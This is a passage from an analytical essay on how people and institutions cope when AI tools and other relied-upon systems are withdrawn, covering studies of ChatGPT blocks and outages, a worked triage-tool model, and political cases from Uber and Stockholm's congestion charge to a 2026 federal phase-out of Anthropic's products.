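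Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared programmers' activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in the four days before and after Italy's block on ChatGPT. They found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of output, though less experienced users improved. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced Italian programmers' output by 6.4%, and that less experienced programmers had gained the most productivity from it.

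The longer period may explain much of the disagreement. A programmer can finish this week's work without help and still fall behind when the next hard problem arrives. Bonabi and colleagues also found that programmers took up new programming languages 8.4% less without ChatGPT. AI seems to have helped these programmers learn, the opposite of what happened to the Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot.

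The block was also easy to avoid. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that programmers had several ways round it and that GitHub Copilot kept working. Bonabi and colleagues checked whether programmers switched to other tools or got round the block, and concluded that neither had much effect on their results. Even so, the 6.4% figure is the effect of losing one early chatbot while others remained available. Losing all the AI tools that programmers use today would probably do far more harm.

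### Outages as unplanned tests

AI services now fail often enough to provide many small tests of how much people depend on them. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* cites a count by the network-testing company Ookla, which found that days with serious disruption across four major AI apps rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

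Investors trade less when ChatGPT is down. Cheng Qiang, Lin Pengkai and Zhao Yue tracked US stock trading during outages, according to SMU, a university in Singapore. Trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level, according to SUFE's *Generative AI and the stock market*. The fall was larger for companies that had just released news, when investors had the most new information to interpret.

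This is good evidence of disruption but almost no evidence about skill. An investor who expects ChatGPT back in an hour can sensibly wait instead of reading a company report unaided. If the withdrawal were permanent, people would have to find another way to work, so the disruption could look worse in the first hour than in the following month. But an outage can also end before slower problems become visible, such as a backlog of postponed work.

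The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted longer, but the developers in Hua's study mostly switched to an older Claude model and kept up their pace. Their experience shows how well the older model replaced Fable 5, not how they would manage without AI.

### People who don't want to work without AI

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to give up language models for four working days and keep a diary. Some postponed tasks until the study ended. Others accepted lower standards, including a graduate student who stopped polishing emails in English. Several hesitated to ask colleagues for help because they feared being a burden.

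Oh and colleagues interpret these problems as signs that people had reorganised their work around AI, not that their skills had declined. That explanation fits the unpolished emails, but all ten participants said AI had got in the way of learning or developing skills. One undergraduate had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and would not have joined the study if an assignment had been due that week. Ten people are too few to show how common each problem is, but a single withdrawal can evidently produce all three.

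In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger experiment that randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. The two-week group did not work significantly longer hours, became slightly less lonely and spent time with more people. Some asked relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to AI. The study did not measure how much work people got done, so they may have produced less in the same hours.

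Participants had to agree to give up AI in exchange for $40 a week. This excluded people who needed it too much to accept the offer, so the results probably understate the disruption for the heaviest users. Even among those in the two-week group who finished the study, about a fifth broke the rules.

METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, also had trouble getting programmers to work without AI. In early 2025, it had found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. It began a larger experiment that August, again choosing at random which tasks developers could use AI for. This time more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had left some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned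 to be done without AI.

These developers typically had ten years' experience, so most could presumably still program unaided. One compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which discouraged people from taking part. The new results suggested that AI now saved time, but METR considers them unreliable because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing.

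Missing participants can badly distort an estimate of how much output people would lose without AI. Suppose 60 of 100 developers would lose 5% of their output and the other 40 would lose 40%. If those 40 refused to join the trial, the trial would measure a loss of 5%, but the average across all 100 is 19%.

Such trials are still possible. METR suggests shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving developers fixed tasks so that they can't hold any back. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would also stop them from choosing tasks, but METR expects this would deter even more people from taking part. An employer could require everyone to take part, although staff might then work slowly without the tool to show how much they need it.

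### Practice without AI and maintained fallbacks

*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a theoretical paper on firms that use AI, lists several ways to keep people in practice. Employers can keep some settings free of AI, require people to handle a minimum number of cases unaided before they get access, or make workers commit to a judgement before they consult the AI. It models the trade-off between the output a firm gives up now and the skills it may need later, but it doesn't test whether these measures preserve skill.

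The Polish centres accidentally came close to testing whether unaided practice preserves skill. Their doctors did 47% of later procedures without AI, which is far more practice than most employers would pay for. If the fall in detection was a real loss of skill, that much practice did not prevent it, and if it was a lapse of attention, more practice may be the wrong remedy.

The tutor in the Turkish school is better evidence, because the researchers assigned it at random and then tested students without it. It worked by changing how the AI helped, without limiting when students could use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) argues that existing data can't show whether AI is eroding skill formation across a population. It proposes experiments that vary whether AI gives answers, hints or feedback, and link usage records to tests of what people can do alone.

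The triage tool could use a similar design by hiding its score until the nurse has entered one. Every nurse would then keep scoring patients, and the hospital could keep comparing the nurses' scores with the tool's. This would take extra time with each patient, and nurses in a hurry might enter a careless score just to see the tool's.

Practice can be worth a surprisingly large cost. In the earlier triage example, launching the tool was worth 2 if withdrawal cost 5, but −4 if the cost rose to 25. Suppose nurses handle a share s of patients without the tool, and this keeps the withdrawal cost at 5. The launch is then worth

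4(1 − s) − 2

which is 1.6 if they handle a tenth of patients unaided and 0 if they handle half. Launching with practice therefore beats not launching as long as s is below a half, leaving aside the nurses' wages. The difficulty is knowing how much practice would keep the cost at 5. The model by Park and colleagues suggests that a fifth of cases would be too little.

The best evidence on maintained fallbacks comes from cases where the fallback was other software, such as the older model that stood in for Fable 5. The support agents who kept part of their gains during outages are a more encouraging sign for human fallbacks, but they had stayed in their jobs throughout. Neither case shows how a hospital would manage after moving its triage nurses to other wards.

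A hospital could test how its nurses cope without an AI triage tool by switching it off for a fortnight, with extra staff on hand, and recording waits and missed emergencies each day. If waits were long at first but soon returned to normal, the problem would be disruption, and a longer handover would help. If nurses kept missing sick patients, they would need retraining. If they triaged well but asked to swap shifts, the problem would be reluctance. To judge the results, the hospital would need to have measured how well the nurses did before it introduced the tool.

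## The politics of withdrawing a system people rely on

A hospital might switch off its triage tool for two weeks, find that its nurses coped well without it, and still keep it. The vendor, the managers who bought the tool and the staff who like it would argue for keeping it, while few patients would know that its use was in question.

### Why public programmes are hard to end

Policy feedback is political scientists' term for how a policy changes later politics, often by creating groups that defend it. Paul Pierson set out the idea in "When Effect Becomes Cause" (1993). A programme gives people benefits they want to keep and sometimes the means to organise, and they plan their lives expecting it to continue.

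Pierson's work on pensions shows that older programmes are harder to cut. Ronald Reagan proposed cutting early-retirement pensions in 1981 and retreated after the Senate condemned the idea 96 to 0. Margaret Thatcher's government got further with Britain's earnings-related state pension, which had existed only since 1978 and had paid out little. It gave up on abolition but cut future benefits in 1986 and offered incentives to move to private pensions. British governments also face fewer veto points than American presidents, so age is only part of the explanation.

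When a system is withdrawn, the people who lose usually know who they are, while the gains are spread thinly across many people. Suppose that removing the triage tool would be worth $10 to each of 50,000 patients and would cost the vendor $200,000. Removal is worthwhile because the patients' total gain of $500,000 exceeds the vendor's loss. But the vendor has reason to spend up to $200,000 resisting it, while no patient has reason to spend more than $10 supporting it.

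Eugene Bardach wrote in 1976 that this imbalance helps explain why governments so rarely end policies. He listed five things that make ending a policy easier: a change of administration, a loss of faith in the ideas behind the policy, general turbulence, measures that reduce the harm of ending it, and a design that allowed for its end. Two years later, Peter deLeon added obstacles that don't depend on lobbying. Officials dislike admitting failure, organisations adapt in order to survive, the law protects some of those affected, and starting a replacement costs money.

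These accounts can make endings sound rarer than they are. The political scientist David Lewis found in 2002 that 62% of the US federal agencies created since 1946 had ended by 1997, and that a change in who held power was one of the main causes. When an agency ended, though, its work may have moved to another agency.

### Growing until users defend the company

Private companies can create this kind of support deliberately. Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry's "Regulatory Entrepreneurship" (2017) describes businesses for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. Such a company starts in a legal grey area, or breaks the law, and tries to become "too big to ban" before officials respond. It then asks its customers to lobby for it. This works best when the product is popular with voters and the company can reach them directly, for example through a phone app.

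In 2015, Uber mobilised its users against New York Mayor Bill de Blasio's plan to cap the number of ride-hailing cars. It added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed long waits or no cars, and invited users to complain to the city. The city dropped the plan. Uber then grew much bigger, which made a ban implausible, but the city could still limit further growth. In August 2018, the council stopped issuing most new ride-hailing licences for a year, while drivers who already had a licence kept it.

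In September 2017, Transport for London, which licenses minicab firms, refused to renew Uber's licence to operate in the city. It cited how Uber reported serious crimes and checked its drivers, among other failings. About 3.5 million Londoners used the app and some 40,000 drivers worked through it. More than 850,000 people signed a petition against the decision.

Uber kept operating after Transport for London refused it a licence, because the law let it continue until its appeal was over. The court had to judge whether Uber was fit to hold a licence at the time of the hearing, nine months after the refusal, so the company had time to improve. By June 2018 it had changed its management and procedures and accepted that the refusal had been right, and it received a 15-month licence with conditions.

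TfL again refused to license Uber in November 2019, after finding that unauthorised drivers had put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. Uber appealed again, kept operating during the appeal, and won an 18-month licence in September 2020. In March 2022, TfL itself granted a 30-month licence, still short of the usual five years.

Uber's right to keep operating during an appeal is enough, without the petition, to explain why its London service was never interrupted. Politicians therefore never had to find out whether Londoners would accept losing the app. The two licence refusals worked rather well as a threat, because they changed how Uber behaved, but neither removed the service.

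### Stockholm's temporary congestion charge

Stockholm's 2006 congestion charge is an example of a system that people tried and then lost. From 3 January to 31 July, the city charged drivers to enter or leave its centre, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. The charge then stopped on schedule, much of the traffic came back, and the city held a referendum on the charge on 17 September.

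Only about a third of residents had supported the charge before the trial. In the referendum, about 51% voted to keep it and 46% voted against. Surrounding municipalities that held their own votes mostly opposed it. The centre-right parties that won the national election on the same day had opposed the charge, but they brought it back permanently in August 2007 and directed the revenue to roads.

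The trial's end date made the charge easier to introduce, and experience with the charge then made it popular. Drivers may have learned that the benefits were larger than they expected, or status quo bias may have made a familiar charge more acceptable. In Edinburgh, a rough comparison, 74% voted against a congestion charge in a 2005 referendum held without a trial. The cities and schemes differed, so the trial alone can't explain the gap in support.

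This reversible deployment worked as intended, since the public saw the results before deciding. It is also a warning to anyone who agrees to a trial believing it will probably end. Gothenburg's charge, introduced in 2013, is more worrying. In 2014, 57% of voters there rejected it in an advisory referendum, but the city kept it, largely because the revenue was already paying for a package of roads and railways. A hospital using a triage tool would be in a similar position if it had already spent the expected savings on a new building.

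### Chicago's mayor and the gunshot detectors

ShotSpotter uses microphones mounted around a city to detect gunfire and alert the police. Chicago signed a large contract for it in 2018. In 2021, the city's inspector general found that only about 9% of some 50,000 alerts had led to evidence of a gun crime. Brandon Johnson promised during his campaign for mayor to end the contract, and announced in February 2024 that he would.

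The police superintendent wanted to keep the system, as did many council members, including some from the neighbourhoods it covered. They argued that it brought officers to shooting victims when nobody had called for help. The council voted 34 to 14 in May to restrict Mayor Johnson's ability to remove it, and 33 to 14 in September to let the police keep it. Johnson replied that the council had no power to make him sign a contract. The service ended on 22 September 2024.

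The mayor won because the contract was due to expire and his side controlled renewal. Two-thirds of the council wanted to keep the system but could not force a renewal. If the contract had run until someone cancelled it, or if the council had controlled renewal, the same votes would probably have saved the system.

The city still paid for an orderly exit. When Johnson announced his decision, the contract had only days left, and he wanted the system to work through the summer, when shootings usually rise. The company agreed to an $8.6 million extension, which covered about seven months of service and two months to remove the equipment. A buyer that has to ask its supplier for a transition period after announcing that it is leaving is in a poor position to bargain. Residents could also still call the emergency number, which the police had continued to answer while the system was in use.

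### The federal phase-out of Anthropic's products

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every US agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful purposes", but the company had refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was over the terms of use rather than any mistake by Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used against foreign firms.

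Accounts differ on how long federal agencies have to stop using Anthropic's technology. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) reports a six-month phase-out for agencies using the products at various levels. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports that the Pentagon has six months and that most other agencies must stop immediately.

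Many civilian agencies quickly stopped using Anthropic's tools. The Treasury, NASA and the government's personnel office told FedScoop within days that they had dropped them or planned to. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had given Claude to all its staff only the previous December. It disabled the service but preserved users' history, according to an email FedScoop obtained. HHS directed staff to ChatGPT and Gemini instead, and the State Department replaced the model behind its internal chatbot, PYMNTS reported.

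The Pentagon depended on Claude much more. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that Anthropic was then the only AI company whose models ran on the Pentagon's classified systems, and that the military was using Claude in the war with Iran, mainly to sift intelligence reports. The memo, dated 6 March, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's technology, and only the department's chief information officer could grant an exemption. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that a unit seeking an exemption had to show that the work was critical to national security, that no viable alternative existed, and that it had a plan to reduce the risk. It isn't clear how many exemptions the Pentagon granted.

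The deadline slipped from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) attributes part of the slippage to a second memo in April, which restarted the 180-day period. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. Hegseth at first barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic. The department narrowed the ban to work on defence contracts, but compliance was still hard to check, because a contractor may not know that a program it buys from one company relies on a model from another.

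By 10 September, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters. Maven, the Palantir system that analyses military data, had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, and that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT models. Michael had represented the Pentagon in the failed negotiations, so his assessment is not neutral. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, but blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, rather than the replacement models.

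The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, according to a BBC report relayed in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). That was a little over seven months after the order.

### Two courts and a partial return

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin put the government's actions on hold, then ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that Lin found the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it proper notice. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor.

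On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion about the other law, upholding the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It also did not accept that the designation punished the company for its opinions.

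On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

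Meanwhile, Claude has returned to civilian government. Bruce (2026) reported in *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic* that in October HHS planned to give Anthropic a contract without competition, so that HHS staff could keep using Claude after a $1 introductory deal expired at the end of the month. On 27 October, the government's purchasing agency extended Anthropic's wider deal, with 40% off usage charges and no minimum purchase, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). The government-wide withdrawal lasted months, but the military's is still in place.

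The episode shows that a government can remove AI from critical infrastructure while using it in a war, if it can pay for rival models and a senior leader insists. It is a poor example of how to decide on a withdrawal. Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon was calling its product a security risk while requiring the company to supply it for up to six more months. A phase-out makes sense when people depend on a system, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim of urgent danger.

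If Lin is right that officials used the power to punish a critic, that also complicates the case for making withdrawal easy. Easier withdrawal would help a government remove a harmful system, but it would also make it easier to threaten a supplier over an unrelated matter.

### The case for users and investors

People in London felt strongly partly because the service was so useful. Passengers had cheap rides in places that black cabs seldom served, and drivers had bought or leased cars to work. Few of them had done anything wrong. A regulator hears about every injury it fails to prevent, but much less about the people who lose a service it closes, such as the shift worker who can no longer get home at 3 am. Users' protests correct for that, even when a company has organised them.

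Some withdrawn systems are hard to replace. Users who objected to losing GPT-4o had a more capable model available and still felt worse off. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, while allied agencies were warning that AI could speed up cyberattacks. People who depended on the tool for defence had to do without it because of a dispute they had no part in.

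Investors can also argue that they invested under the existing rules. If officials can end a business without showing harm, other companies will charge the government more or refuse to deal with it, which will leave the public worse off later. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business because of the designation. Trade associations, investors, retired officers and employees of OpenAI and Google supported the company in court. The rivals' employees had little commercial reason to help, which suggests that their worry about arbitrary treatment was genuine.

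Pollman and Barry add that breaking into a regulated market can benefit the public, because old rules sometimes protect established firms more than customers. The gains from withdrawing a system are sometimes concentrated in one group. London's black-cab drivers, for example, campaigned hard against Uber and stood to gain from its removal.

These arguments justify a high standard of evidence and a decent handover, but not a user veto. A person hit by a driverless car, or a resident whom the police stop after a false gunshot alert, is harmed by a service they didn't choose and, unlike its users, has no app through which to protest. Users may also support a system because they notice its immediate benefits but can't see its harms. Patients might like a triage tool that shortens the average wait and never learn that it ranks some of them too low.

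### Techniques that make withdrawal easier

| Technique | Best supporting case | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Partial restriction | New York's 2018 limit on new ride-hailing licences | It limits growth and removes little |
| Notice period | Chicago's seven months | Opponents used the time to organise two votes |
| Ready substitute | Models that replaced Claude at the Pentagon | The Pentagon is unusually rich, and its own officials judged the result |
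| Compensation | US military base closures | Aid came together with a new voting procedure |
| Exemptions for existing users | New York drivers who kept their licences | Exemptions can last indefinitely |
| Data export and switching rules | HHS's preserved user history | Nobody has measured the effect |
| A new decision-maker | Chicago's mayor | Stockholm's new government kept what it had opposed |

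A partial restriction divides the opposition because people who keep their service have less reason to fight it. Under California's order restricting Waymo on freeways, most riders could still get a car. This approach can't help when the fault affects every use of the system.

The value of notice depends on how much harm the system does during the notice period. In the triage example, a bad tool does 20 of harm per period. Suppose that removing it abruptly causes 25 of harm, while giving half a period's notice cuts this to 5. The tool does another 10 of harm during the notice period, so an orderly withdrawal causes 15 in total and is better. If the tool did 50 of harm per period, an orderly withdrawal would cause 30, and the hospital should stop using it at once.

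Having a substitute is the measure best supported by the AI cases, though all the evidence comes from replacing one model with another. The Pentagon's experience doesn't show how analysts would manage if they had to read the intelligence reports themselves. It does suggest paying for a second supplier before a dispute with the first, since the Pentagon had to introduce its alternatives during a war.

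None of the four main cases tests compensation well. American military bases are a better example, since each closure hurts one town badly and saves every taxpayer a little. For about a decade after 1977, the United States closed hardly any major bases. Congress then let an independent commission draw up lists of closures, which Congress had to accept or reject as a whole, and nearly a hundred major bases closed in four rounds between 1988 and 1995. Affected towns received help with planning and redevelopment. Voting on a whole list probably mattered more than the aid, since no member of Congress could vote to save just one base.

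Exemptions for existing users reduce opposition from the people with the most to lose, but they can also let the harm continue. The Pentagon's conditions are a sensible model because a unit had to show that it had no alternative, not just that it had grown used to Claude. An exemption for a hospital's triage tool should also have its own end date, or the hospital will have little reason to train its nurses to work without the tool.

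Rules on switching providers aim to prevent dependence from building up. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers the right to move their data to another provider. As adopted, the Act caps the customer's notice period at two months, normally limits the move to 30 days, and bans switching charges from January 2027. Exported records would help a hospital change vendors, but they would not include the vendor's model or help a nurse who had forgotten how to triage. HHS's preserved history may have made it easier for staff to return to Claude, but that helps to reverse a withdrawal, not to carry one out.

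Lewis's figures on agencies, the Chicago case and the closure of New York's chatbot by a new mayor all support the idea that a change of leadership makes a system easier to withdraw. But such a change is neither necessary nor sufficient. The administration that expelled Claude had itself given it to every HHS employee two months earlier, and London's mayor, who took office after Uber received its first licence, still could not remove the company. A new leader may also find an inherited system useful. Peterson notes that a leader who wants to turn an agency against opponents normally has to persuade many human officials, any of whom might refuse or talk to the press. An automated review process removes much of that obstacle, so the successor with the worst intentions may have the strongest reason to keep it.
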